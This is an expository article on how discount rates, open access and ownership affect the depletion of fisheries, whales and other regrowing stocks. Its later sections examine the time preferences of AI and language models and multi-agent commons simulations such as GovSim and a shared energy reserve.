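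Hepburn (2003), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Resource Collapse*, showed that a planner who discounts hyperbolically can cause a collapse that nobody foresaw, by always planning to lower consumption and never doing so. In his simplest model, this happens if the resource regrows at a rate within a certain range and the stock is already close to its minimum viable population. Duncan, Hepburn and Papachristodoulou, in *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate*, found that repeatedly restarting the plan can shrink a stock so much that extinction becomes the best choice, even for a planner who could commit to a plan.

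Hepburn offered his model as an explanation for the collapses of the Peruvian anchovy and the Atlantic cod. It could explain them, but open access or an overestimate of the stock would produce the same falling catches, so we can't tell from the collapses alone which was responsible.

Foresight may not be enough to prevent the problem. With η = 1 and steady growth, a planner who knows that every successor will start afresh still takes 2 percent a year. Arvaniti, Krishnamurthy and Crépin (2023), in *Time-consistent renewable resource management with present bias and regime shifts*, studied regulators who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future and who correctly expect their successors to do the same. The stronger this bias, the more they extract. They also face a threshold below which the stock grows much more slowly. A higher threshold leads them to extract more rather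 than less, because the fish they leave behind are more likely to be part of a slow-growing stock.

Both kinds of planner need a way to bind their successors, such as a treaty or a law that is hard to change. Without one, a falling discount rate can harm a living stock in the same way as a high constant rate, even if every planner cares about the distant future.

This table lists how each condition affects the chance that extinction is the most profitable plan:

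| Condition | Effect on the chance of extinction | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The last animal is worth catching and δ is above 2r | Makes extinction the best plan under Clark's assumptions | Clark's 1973 papers |
| Catching costs rise without limit as the stock thins | Rules it out at any δ, unless there is a minimum viable population | Sinn |
| Animals gather in schools, so the last ones stay cheap to catch | Raises it | Sinn |
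| The starting stock is large, and payoffs have diminishing returns | Lowers it, even if δ is above the growth potential | Cropper and colleagues |
| The stock is just above its minimum viable size, and fishing below that size pays | Makes extinction the best plan at any δ | Cropper |
| A larger living stock brings a higher payoff | Lowers it, sometimes even if δ exceeds growth at every stock size | Olson and Roy |
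| People pay the owner to keep the species alive | Lowers it | Olson and Roy |
| Growth is random and the planner is very averse to risk | Raises it, and can leave no stock size safe | Mitra and Roy |
| Discount rates fall with delay and each planner starts afresh | Raises it, without anyone intending it | Hepburn; Duncan and colleagues |
| Regulators favour the present and expect successors to do the same | Raises extraction | Arvaniti and colleagues |

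## Have high discount rates emptied real fisheries?

Whether a profit-seeking owner would empty a real fishery depends largely on how quickly the cost of catching fish rises as they become scarce. Economists have tried to estimate this for working fleets. Their results and the histories of deep-sea fishing and whaling suggest that depletion is more often due to open access and overestimated stocks than to impatient owners. The most likely examples of Clark's result are a few very slow-growing deep-sea fish.

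### Four fisheries where profit favors more fish

Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007) reported in *Economics of overexploitation revisited* that about 25 percent of the world's fisheries held fewer fish than the MSY stock in 2007. To find out whether maximizing profit could justify such small stocks, they estimated the MEY stock, which gives the largest discounted profit, in four fisheries: two for tuna in the western and central Pacific, and two in Australia, for tiger prawns and for orange roughy, a deep-sea fish that can live for more than 100 years. In all four, the MEY stock was larger than the MSY stock.

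The reason was the stock effect. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn worked, boats needed 20 to 30 percent less effort to land the same or a slightly smaller catch once the fish reached their target numbers. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, landing the same catch with that much less effort requires a stock 25 to 43 percent larger. The three researchers concluded that fishing a stock to extinction would never pay, because "fishing profits become negative long before biomass is fully depleted".

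We can check how much this finding demands of each species. At the MSY stock, one more fish adds nothing to growth, so an owner keeps that many only if the stock effect alone matches the discount rate. In the Gordon–Schaefer model, this requires

b/(1 − 2b) ≥ δ/r,

where b is the break-even stock as a share of K. Norse, Brooke and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability of deep-sea fisheries*, estimated r for dozens of fish, mostly from the greatest age each species reaches. With their figures, the break-even stock has to be at least this large:

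| Fish | Growth rate r | Smallest break-even stock at δ = 5% | Smallest break-even stock at δ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peruvian anchoveta | 300% | 2% of K | 3% of K |
| Slender armourhead | 80% | 6% | 10% |
| Atlantic cod | 40% | 10% | 17% |
| Orange roughy | 6% | 31% | 38% |

A cod owner with a discount rate of 5 percent keeps the MSY stock if fishing starts to lose money when a tenth of the unfished stock is left. For orange roughy, fishing must start to lose money when nearly a third is left. Orange roughy gather in dense groups over underwater mountains to spawn, so boats may still fill their nets when the total stock is much smaller than that. The growth rate of 6 percent is also uncertain, because the same rule of thumb gives 9 percent with New Zealand's estimate of the species' natural death rate, 4.5 percent a year.

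### The argument in *Land Economics*

In *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (2010), Clark, Munro and Sumaila argued that exterminating a fish stock might still be a private owner's best strategy. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton (2010) replied in a comment with the same title that nobody could presume such an outcome. They held that the stock that gives the maximum economic yield may be larger than the stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even if a species grows very slowly and the discount rate is much higher than its growth rate.

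The table in the previous section contains such a case, with a break-even stock of 40 percent of K. But in 2007 the same three researchers had claimed that extinction would never pay, which is much stronger than saying that extinction cannot be presumed. In 1973 Clark had called overexploitation, perhaps to the point of extinction, "a definite possibility". By 2010 the two sides mainly disagreed about how often real fisheries meet the conditions.

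They also disagreed about how to model fishing. According to Munro and Sumaila, Grafton's side objected that Clark's analysis still assumed that doubling the effort doubles the catch from a given stock. The estimates by Grafton's side allowed for diminishing returns to effort. In the rejoinder, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources* (Clark, Munro and Sumaila 2010), Clark worked out what follows from Grafton's more general model.

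### The α + β condition

Suppose a fleet's yearly catch is

h = q·E^α·x^β,

where E is fishing effort (boats, crews and fuel), x is the stock and q is a constant. The Gordon–Schaefer model sets both α and β to 1. A value of α below 1 means that each extra boat adds less to the catch than the one before. The exponent β is the power in Sinn's formula, which is below 1 for fish that gather in schools.

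To drive a stock to extinction, an owner has to keep taking a larger share of it each year than it can replace. Write u for that share, so that the catch is u·x. Solving for the effort needed and dividing its cost by the catch shows that the cost per fish is proportional to

x^((1 − α − β)/α).

If α + β is more than 1, the exponent is negative, so the cost per fish rises without limit as the stock shrinks and eventually exceeds any price. Extinction is then never the most profitable plan, however high δ is. If α + β equals 1, the cost per fish stays the same however few are left. If α + β is less than 1, the last fish are cheaper to catch than the first, because a small catch needs only a few boats and they don't get in each other's way. In the last two cases, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction the most profitable plan.

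This table shows what happens to the cost per fish when the owner takes the same share of a shrinking stock:

| α | β | α + β | Cost per fish at 10% of the original stock | Cost per fish at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 times as high | 100 times as high |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
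| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 times | 0.16 times |

Grafton and his co-authors had specifically defended their model of one of the four fisheries. Munro and Sumaila report that the estimates of α and β for that fishery add up to exactly 1, so by Clark's proof extinction can be profitable there. Allowing for diminishing returns to effort, which Grafton's group had presented as a correction to Clark, makes extinction possible in more cases. Without diminishing returns, α is 1, and the sum falls to 1 only if β is zero, which means the size of the stock has no effect on the catch.

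An estimate of 1 does not mean that extinction would be the most profitable plan for that fishery. Suppose α and β are both one half, the species has an r of 6 percent, and a fish sells for 10 dollars. If each fish costs 1 dollar to catch when the fleet takes 6 percent of the stock a year, extinction is the most profitable plan at any discount rate above 6.75 percent. If each fish costs 4 dollars, the threshold is 18 percent. At 5 dollars or more, no discount rate makes extinction the most profitable plan, because with α at one half the last boat's fish cost twice the average, and sending out another boat would lose money.

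An estimate of exactly 1 is also on the dividing line, so a small error would reverse the theoretical conclusion, though it would matter much less in practice. With a sum of 1.05, the model rules out extinction, but the cost per fish in the table rises by only about 60 percent as the stock falls by 99 percent. A stock that small could easily die out from disease or a few bad breeding seasons.

Sinn criticized Vernon Smith's model, which in effect sets α + β to 1, and gave a reason to doubt low values of α. He thought that returns to effort might seem to diminish because something else, such as equipment, stays fixed. An owner planning for the long term can change everything, so α should be close to 1 except where boats crowd each other. If he is right, estimates based on a few years of fishing could make extinction look more profitable than it is.

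In *Maximum economic yield*, Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (2010) used the general model to examine when the MEY stock exceeds the MSY stock, including cases where the discount rate is higher than r. They concluded that the discounted profit target is both sustainable and profitable over a wide range of values. Neither this paper nor Clark's proof establishes how many of the world's fisheries have α + β above 1, which would require estimates for each fishery.

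### Orange roughy and armourhead

Trawlers began to catch orange roughy off New Zealand in the late 1970s. After Australian crews found fish spawning over the St Helens Seamount, the annual world catch passed 100,000 tonnes. Other fleets opened grounds off Namibia in 1995, off Chile in 1998 and in the southwest Indian Ocean in 1999. Catches soon collapsed at most of these grounds. Australia eventually closed the St Helens fishery and declared the species threatened in 2006.

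Norse and colleagues explain much of this with what they call Clark's Law, the simpler version of his result, in which a discount rate above r is enough. They treat open access as a separate problem. Orange roughy, with an r of about 6 percent, is a plausible example of Clark's Law, but most deep-sea fish are not. Of the 26 exploited deep-sea species whose growth rates they estimated, only five grew by less than 10 percent a year, and the average was about 31 percent.

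Ignorance could also explain the collapses. Tingley (2018), in *Global review of orange roughy*, links the booms and busts to a poor understanding of how productive the species was. Norse and colleagues report that in some places fleets emptied small stocks before any effective rules existed. In others, scientists at first overestimated the stock, and managers allowed large catches to bring it down to its target size. Even a very patient owner would fish an untouched stock down to a target size, so the early boom is not a sign of impatience. New Zealand and Australian stocks mostly kept declining after managers cut catches to levels they thought were safe, possibly because few young fish survived for several decades.

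If Grafton and colleagues are right about the MEY stock of Australian orange roughy, the trawlers also took far more than a profit-maximizing owner would have allowed. Subsidies are a further complication, since Norse and colleagues believe that many deep-sea fleets can operate only because governments subsidize them. A subsidy lowers the cost of catching each fish, so emptying a stock can be profitable for the fleet even when it is a loss for the country paying the subsidy.

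The slender armourhead, a North Pacific fish, followed almost the same course even though it grows much faster. Soviet trawlers discovered it over a chain of underwater mountains in 1967, and Japanese trawlers joined them two years later. Their combined catch peaked at about 180,000 tonnes in 1973, from a stock first estimated at between 240,000 and 350,000 tonnes. Japanese boats caught 54 tonnes an hour in 1972 and less than one tonne an hour from 1978.

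The armourhead's r is about 80 percent, so liquidating the stock would be worthwhile only to an owner with a discount rate above 80 percent a year, even if the last fish cost no more to catch than the first. Competition between two fleets is a simpler explanation for its collapse. The collapse of both this fast-growing species and the slow-growing orange roughy suggests that at least some of the roughy's decline also had causes other than discounting.

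### How impatient are reef fishermen?

Coral reefs are a better place to look for very high discount rates, since many of their fishermen are poor. *Time discounting and the overexploitation of coral reefs* (Teh, Teh and colleagues, 2013) covers 48 small-scale reef fisheries around the world. It estimates the growth rate of each fishery's stock from the life histories of its fish, then compares it with the official discount rate that governments use to judge policies and with an inferred private rate for the fishermen.

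The reef fishermen's private discount rate averaged 107 percent a year. At that rate, with continuous compounding, 100 dollars due next year is worth 34 dollars today. Teh and colleagues found that official rates looked too low to reflect the fishermen's short-term outlook, and that the private rate better matched the overexploited state of most reefs. They recommended that governments use private rates to judge fishing policies.

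This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because open access would leave the reefs in much the same condition. Norse and colleagues estimate an r of 38 percent for the leopard coral grouper. If its break-even stock is a tenth of K, a sole owner in the Gordon–Schaefer model would keep 50 percent of K when discounting at 5 percent and 14 percent of K when discounting at 107 percent. Open access would leave 10 percent, even if every fisherman were patient. A biologist counting fish would call the reef overfished at either 14 or 10 percent, and would find it hard to tell whether a high discount rate or open access was the cause.

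Open access and a lack of credit can also make patient fishermen act as if they were impatient. In that case, changing the rules of the fishery or reducing poverty may protect the reef more than trying to change the fishermen's attitudes.

### Whaling as a historical test

Whales grow slowly and nobody owned them, so both Clark's result and the theory of open access suggest that they were in danger. But according to *Natural Resources*, a chapter in Davis, Gallman and Gleiter's (1997) history of the industry, nineteenth-century American whalers did little damage to the sperm whale.

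They estimated how many whales were killed from the oil that ships brought home. A sperm whale yielded between 25 and 45 barrels, depending on whose estimate they used. They added a tenth for whales that escaped and died of their wounds, and adjusted for Americans taking about three-quarters of the world's catch. This gave between 184,000 and 331,000 whales killed from 1805 to 1900. The original stock outside the North Atlantic was between 1.8 and 2.4 million, so whalers killed between 8 and 18 percent of it. Even in 1837, the peak year, Americans took less than half a percent of the original stock.

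Two more findings support this conclusion. The average oil yield per whale did not fall over the century, as it should have if hunting had left a younger population. Whalers also preferred large bulls, which produced up to four times as much oil as cows, and a population can lose many of its bulls without having fewer calves. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that hunting may have thinned some local groups in the western Indian Ocean and the Sea of Japan.

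Sperm whales survived a century of open access, probably because hunting them from sailing ships cost so much that the break-even stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model was high. California's gray whales, which numbered perhaps 11,000 to 20,000 before intensive hunting, were overhunted but recovered under protection. Davis and colleagues describe twentieth-century whaling as much more destructive, though more than 850,000 sperm whales remained in the late 1970s.

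A third explanation for overhunting is that whaling ships have no other use. Whalers consider the cost of a ship when they decide whether to buy it, but once they own a ship they can't sell, they consider only its running costs. In the earlier example, the full cost of catching a whale rises to the price of a whale when 15,000 whales are left. If running costs are 40 percent of the full cost, the existing ships keep hunting until only 6,000 are left. The whales then need about 20 years without hunting to get back to 15,000.

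Munro and Sumaila describe two studies of this effect. Robert McKelvey showed in the 1980s that, under open access, ships with no other use can drive a stock well below the level at which new ships would stop entering the fishery. Clark and Lamberson applied this kind of model to whaling in 1982 and found that adjustment could take several decades because whale stocks grow so slowly. Government buyouts of surplus boats can make the problem worse, because owners who expect a buyout will build more boats.

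In the whale example, the three causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Whales left | Yearly profit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access, ships can leave freely | 15,000 | None | The stock stays there |
| A sole owner with a discount rate of 10% | 24,500 | About 4 million dollars | The stock stays there |
| Open access, ships have no other use | As few as 6,000 | Too little to pay for the ships | The stock recovers as the ships wear out |

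Real records would rarely separate the causes this neatly. To use the table, a historian would need the size of the stock, the whalers' profits after paying for their ships, and several decades of stable prices and technology. Causes also combine. Clark, Clarke and Munro showed in 1979 that a sole owner whose fleet has no other use should usually keep fishing while a depleted stock recovers, instead of stopping at once. An observer may mistake such an owner for an impatient one.

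Fleets from several countries hunted whales in the Antarctic in the twentieth century, and none of them owned the whales. Clark's theorem is about a sole owner, so it cannot by itself explain why the fleets overhunted.

### When somebody controls the catch

A change in ownership is a more direct test, because it removes open access without changing the fishermen. Christopher Costello and his colleagues studied 11,135 fisheries over half a century. Some had adopted catch shares, which give each holder a right to part of the total catch. According to Reason's *One Fish, Ten Fish*, they concluded that catch shares halt the trend towards widespread collapse and can even reverse it. Catch shares would have made less difference if the fishermen's impatience had been the main cause of collapse.

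The test is somewhat confounded. Catch shares may also make fishermen more patient in practice, because a secure right removes the fear of losing the fish to others, and fisheries that adopt them may be better managed in other ways. Limits on access also do not always work. *Three Pillars of Fisheries* (Grafton, 2014) reports that open access led to gross overfishing of Canada's northern cod in the 1960s. Canada later controlled both access and the total harvest, but fishing continued at the same unsustainable rates in the 1980s.

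Economists still disagree about when ownership helps. Barrett (2024) found in a model that open access is more efficient than private ownership for fish that migrate over long distances, even if enforcing property rights costs nothing. Banzhaf (2026), in *Are Open Access Fisheries Really Preferable?*, changed the model so that boats can vary how intensively they fish and raise each other's costs, which made private ownership more efficient.

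Fleets from many countries share the Pacific tuna fishery. *Bioeconomic losses from overharvesting tuna*, by Kompas, Che and Grafton, estimated that maximizing discounted profit would mean larger stocks of all three main species and smaller catches than at present, for a gain of more than 3 billion dollars. A single owner using the same discount rate would therefore fish less than the fleets do, so discounting at that rate cannot be what keeps the stocks small.

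Norway was a patient owner of its herring. The spring-spawning herring collapsed in the early 1970s, and the few that survived stayed in Norwegian waters, which made Norway the sole owner in practice. The government banned fishing for 20 years. Profits delayed that long lose 63 percent of their value at a discount rate of 5 percent and 86 percent at 10 percent. Per Sandberg of the Norwegian Directorate of Fisheries later judged the ban by Clark and Munro's 1975 rule for the best stock size and concluded that it had been a sound investment, though it demanded great patience. Norway's boats and crews could easily move to other work, so the ban cost them less than it would have cost a fleet without that option.

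## How impatient are today's AI systems, and what do they do with a stock that regrows?

Economists usually have to infer a fishing fleet's discount rate from its loans, profits and catches. In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the rate by setting a discount factor, γ. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have no such setting for money or fish, but researchers can infer a rate from their choices between payments at different dates. Researchers have also let AI systems draw on stocks that regrow and compared the results with those of an optimizer with a known discount factor. The comparison is harder to interpret when several systems share one stock, because patient users who fail to coordinate may empty it as fast as a single impatient owner.

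### Discount factors as yearly rates

The yearly rate is −ln γ times the number of steps in a year:

| Discount factor γ | Yearly rate if a step is a day | Yearly rate if a step is a month | Yearly rate if a step is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3,846% | 126% | 10.5% |
| 0.95 | 1,872% | 62% | 5.1% |
| 0.99 | 367% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 36.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 3.65% | 0.12% | 0.01% |

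For a system that decides once a day, γ = 0.99 is a discount rate of 367 percent a year, more than three times the average private rate that Teh and colleagues inferred for reef fishermen. With γ = 0.9999, the rate is 3.65 percent a year with daily decisions and 88 percent with hourly ones.

Tannira and Bettencourt note that reinforcement learning developers mostly choose the discount factor γ for computational convenience. A developer might choose 0.99 because it makes training easier and end up with a system far more impatient than intended. Tannira and Bettencourt also report that weaker discounting can greatly improve performance on complex tasks, which gives developers a reason to train more patient systems.

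### Clark's test, one step at a time

Suppose a small, uncrowded fish stock grows by a factor A in each step, and that the price and the cost of catching a fish never change. A fish caught now earns a profit of 1. The same fish left in the water becomes A fish one step later, and each of them is worth γ today. Leaving it pays if

A·γ > 1.

Taking logarithms of this condition gives Clark's simpler rule. A manager gains by catching every fish if the discount rate exceeds the stock's growth rate, and otherwise keeps some.

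A and γ have to refer to the same length of step. A whale stock that grows by 5 percent a year grows by about 0.014 percent a day. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, A·γ is about 0.990, so the manager kills every whale. With γ = 0.9999, A·γ is about 1.00004, so the manager keeps some alive.

Clark's stricter condition, which accounts for hunting getting cheaper as the herd grows, becomes A²·γ < 1. For his blue whales, with A = 1.10 a year, γ must be below 0.83 a year to meet it, compared with 0.91 under the simpler test.

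The test also works for a planner who uses the stock directly. With η = 1, the stock is multiplied by A·γ every step, so if A·γ is 0.9, about a third of it is left after ten steps.

### Do language models have a discount rate?

*Utility Engineering* (2025) estimated how much language models discount future money. For each delay, it found the future sum that a model valued as much as 1,000 dollars now. The answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbola, so its discount rate fell as the delay grew. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models better than smaller ones. But the main analysis left out models whose answers formed no consistent curve, so these results apply only to models with something like a stable time preference.

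Such models may be in the minority. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave language models a choice between smaller payments sooner and larger ones later, and most models' choices appeared inconsistent with standard discounting. Models that reason at length before answering were more consistent in their choices generally, but they still took little account of how money loses value over time.

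Where researchers could estimate a language model's discount rate, it was lower than people's. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The questionnaire measures impatience as a number k, where a payment due in D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value today. People have a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were three to eight times lower. At these rates, 100 dollars due in a year is worth about 17 dollars today to people and between 39 and 63 dollars to the models.

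The models were therefore more patient than people, but they still discounted the first year heavily, at the equivalent of a constant rate of 47 to 95 percent. If they treated whales as they treat small sums of money, they would fail Clark's test in that first year. With hyperbolic discounting, the rate falls to about 2 percent a year for payments 50 years away, but a manager who makes a new plan every year would apply the high first-year rate again each time. The questionnaire may also partly measure what a model has learned about market interest rates rather than its patience.

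Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that these preferences were unstable. When models wrote out their reasoning first, a small model became more biased towards the present and a somewhat larger one became more patient. In a separate test, 30 models chose between 20,000 dollars in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the earlier payment could meet. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, picked the later payment about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. It had failed to use the deadline, though someone who saw only its choices might call it patient. Several of the most capable models chose correctly in 95 to 100 percent of cases.

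People can also change a model's time preference. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity and multiplied by about 3.4 the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, got a similar result by changing only the prompt. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A language model's discount rate therefore depends partly on its instructions, and its answers about money are weak evidence of how it would manage a forest.

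### A fishery in which nobody needs to be impatient

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests how language models manage a shared stock in a simulation called GovSim. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month each agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than five tons are left, the stock collapses for good. Most groups of language models failed to preserve the stock. They did much better when they considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

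Ordinary impatience can't explain these failures, but rivalry between the agents can. The stock doubles every month, so a sole manager can catch 50 tons every month forever, or catch all 100 tons at once. With a discount factor of γ a month, the first plan is worth 50/(1 − γ), which is more than 100 whenever γ is above 0.5. A manager would therefore empty the lake only with a discount rate above about 830 percent a year.

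*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) makes this clearer because its agents all had the same discount factor, γ = 0.9 a month, which is a discount rate of 126 percent a year. The researchers trained simple reinforcement-learning agents on a version of the GovSim fishery. They compared several ways of learning and tested each for 12 months, starting with a full lake.

Agents that learned independently, each from its own catch, emptied the lake in the first month. Each tried to take about 48 tons on average, nearly half the fish in the lake, and got 20. Half of every agent's choices during training were random, so the others often took large catches, which gave each agent little reason to leave fish behind.

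Under Kant-Q, the method the paper introduces, each agent looks for the action it would want all of them to take. Agents update their estimates only after steps in which everyone happened to choose the same catch. They also share a random seed, a starting number that makes them all try the same actions during training. These agents learned to take ten tons a month each, and the lake's fish stock survived. Over the year each caught 120 tons, six times as much as an independent learner. This matched the best common plan, which Bharadwaj and colleagues calculated directly as if one decision-maker controlled the whole fleet. Groups of 200 agents did just as well.

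All of these agents discounted at the same rate, so differences in patience cannot explain the different outcomes. Without the shared seed, agents using Kant-Q rarely chose the same catch, and their lake lasted 5.4 months on average. The method also depends on everyone using it, since it cannot detect or punish an agent that takes more than its share.

The best common plan comes close to a test of a single manager, but the stock grew too fast for the test to measure impatience. With γ = 0.9, A·γ is 1.8, well above the threshold. If the stock had grown by 10 percent a year, like Clark's blue whales, A·γ would have been about 0.91 a month, and a single manager's best plan would have been to catch everything.

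### Four households and a shared energy reserve

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, asked when language models begin to run down a shared stock, and how patient an optimizer would have to be to do better. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and xAI's Grok-4.3. In each run, four copies of one model played four households that produce electricity by day and need it at night.

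Each of the four households had a daytime surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) and a nighttime demand of 10 kWh, 3 of which it could switch off. It could store the surplus in its own battery or put some of it in a shared reserve, which it could draw on at night. It had to buy expensive grid power to meet any remaining demand. Together, the households' nighttime demand exceeded their daytime surplus by 11 kWh.

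The reserve held up to 60 kWh and regrew by the same logistic rule as a fish stock. It started at 30 kWh, the level at which it regrew fastest. Heavy use also reduced its capacity, as it does in a battery. The four main conditions differed only in the speed of regrowth, which put the households' combined need at 80, 100, 110 or 120 percent of the most the reserve could replace in a round.

Each copy's goal in the prompt was to keep its own electricity supply going for as long as the run lasted. The prompt described the reserve as finite and shared, and included a warning that heavy withdrawals would reduce its capacity for everyone. It contained no instruction to protect the reserve or cooperate, and the copies could not communicate or see what the others had taken. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but this number was not disclosed to the models, so they could not plan to use up the reserve just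 before the end.

Conserving the reserve took only a small sacrifice. In the harshest of the four conditions, the reserve could replace 9.17 kWh a round, 1.83 less than the households needed. If each household had used about half a kilowatt-hour less a night, the shortfall would have almost disappeared, leaving only a little wear on the reserve.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion by the reserve gap, the average shortfall below the level of fastest regrowth. The gap is 0 if the reserve never falls below that level and would be 1 if the reserve were empty throughout. They ran each model ten times in each of the four main conditions, ten times with faster regrowth and higher demand, and ten times with more reasoning effort, for a total of 180 runs.

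They compared the results with two calculations. In one, a single planner chose a common policy to get the best service for all four households. In the other, each household looked after only its own service, as under open access. The table shows the reserve gaps:

| Need as a share of peak regrowth | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Rival households, γ = 0.90 | Rival households, γ = 0.95 | One planner, γ = 0.90 |
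|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0 | 0 |
| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0 | 0 |
| 120%, faster regrowth and higher demand | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.021 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy when regrowth could cover the households' needs, and ran it down when it could not. With need at 120 percent of peak regrowth, the reserve fell below its best level between rounds 5 and 7, and by the end it was effectively empty in 29 of the 30 runs. An empty reserve cannot regrow on its own, and none of the groups restored it. The households bore the cost themselves, buying more than 93 percent of their grid power in the second half of the run.

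More reasoning effort helped only Gemini, whose reserve gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT and Grok did no better. Gemini had the same instructions at both effort levels, so poor planning probably caused much of its depletion.

### Were the models impatient?

According to the calculation, four households that each cared only about their own supply would have conserved the reserve if they gave the next round 95 percent of the weight of the present one (γ = 0.95). At 90 percent, they would have run it down in scarcity, much as the models did. Grok's average reserve followed almost the same path as the calculation for γ = 0.90. Gemini's results fell between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's between 0.91 and 0.92. This is why Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the groups "impatient optimisers".

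The label describes the path of the reserve, not the models' preferences. The researchers used the factor γ only in calculations they made separately from the runs. They say that limited planning, a poor understanding of how the reserve regrows, and failure to coordinate could all have produced the same path, and that they cannot distinguish these causes with their experiment.

The results with faster regrowth and higher demand also cast doubt on the idea that the models are impatient in the simple sense of having a fixed discount factor. Their reserve gaps in that condition were more than three times as large as that of rival households with γ = 0.90. A discount factor that fits the models' behavior with the slower reserve predicts much less depletion of the faster one than occurred.

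In the four main conditions, a single planner with γ = 0.90 conserves the reserve completely. Rival households with the same discount factor empty it because each counts only its own benefit from the energy it leaves behind. In the calculations, the reserve would have been saved if the households had not been rivals or had put enough weight on the future.

No run had one copy controlling all four households, so the experiment cannot show what a sole manager would do. Such a run might still reveal little about impatience, because the reserve regrows so quickly. Even in the slowest condition, a nearly empty reserve grows by about 61 percent a round, which gives a threshold for γ of about 0.62 a round in Clark's test. A manager much less patient than those in the calculations would therefore still have good reason to leave some energy in the reserve.

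The calculations cover only policies that use the same fractions in every round, and the search for the rival households' best policies was approximate. They also assume that the game never ends, whereas the real runs stopped after 24 rounds. The models depleted the stock early, so it is unlikely that they were taking more because they expected the game to end soon. All the groups consisted of copies of one model following one prompt, so mixed groups, or groups whose members could talk to each other, might behave differently.

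### Rules, votes and larger groups

GovSim's other successors show that a group can fail for reasons unrelated to time. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write laws for their fishery as short computer programs and vote on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round and dropped out permanently if it could not cover a shortfall from its savings.

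When the lake could feed everyone, groups that could make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 75 percent of runs, compared with 52.5 percent for groups that could not. This difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of tests. When the lake's capacity gradually fell until it could sustainably supply only 28 of the 35 units the group needed, the ability to make laws made almost no difference, with success rates of 2.5 percent for groups that had it and zero for those that did not.

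Even a perfectly patient manager could not have fed all five agents from that shrinking lake without savings from elsewhere. The others could have survived by removing a member early. The agents often proposed this but passed only 1.6 percent of the laws that would immediately remove a named member. When Rehm gave one agent the power to pass laws without a vote, the success rate rose to 15 percent, which was not a significant improvement. A shared fund of 100 units raised it to 27.5 percent, as did letting the agents reason for longer. The agents failed mostly because they disagreed over who should bear the loss.

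Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, asked three models to write strategies for several games, then played the strategies against each other in groups of up to 256. In one game, players share a stock that regrows fully if everyone holds back, but is gone forever if everyone takes as much as they can in a single round. A player's score is the undiscounted total they collect over 20 rounds, so a unit in round 20 counts as much as one in round 1.

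Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy whichever assistants earn the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the groups did poorly. They point to a similar problem outside the laboratory, where programs collecting training data for language models have accidentally knocked small code-hosting websites offline.

The game also shows that a known end date can make a patient group look impatient. Players get the highest total score by holding back for 19 rounds and taking everything in the 20th. Even a patient group would leave nothing behind, because later rounds don't count toward the score.

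### One AI system that sets the catch

A regulator could train a reinforcement-learning system to set the total catch for a whole fishery. The system would be the sole manager, so Clark's test would apply to it directly. The outcome would depend on γ, how fast the species grows and how often the system sets a new limit.

The table gives the value of γ that the system must exceed to keep any fish at all, if the price and the cost of catching each fish stay constant. The growth rates are those estimated by Norse and colleagues, with the whales from the earlier examples added:

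| Stock | Growth rate r a year | Daily limits | Monthly limits | Yearly limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruvian anchoveta | 300% | 0.99181 | 0.779 | 0.050 |
| Atlantic cod | 40% | 0.99890 | 0.967 | 0.670 |
| Orange roughy | 6% | 0.99984 | 0.995 | 0.942 |
| Whales | 5% | 0.99986 | 0.996 | 0.951 |

With γ = 0.99, a system that sets yearly limits keeps all four stocks. One that sets monthly limits keeps the anchoveta and the cod but catches every orange roughy and every whale. If it sets daily limits, its best policy is to drive all four stocks to extinction, including the anchoveta, one of the fastest-growing fish in the sea.

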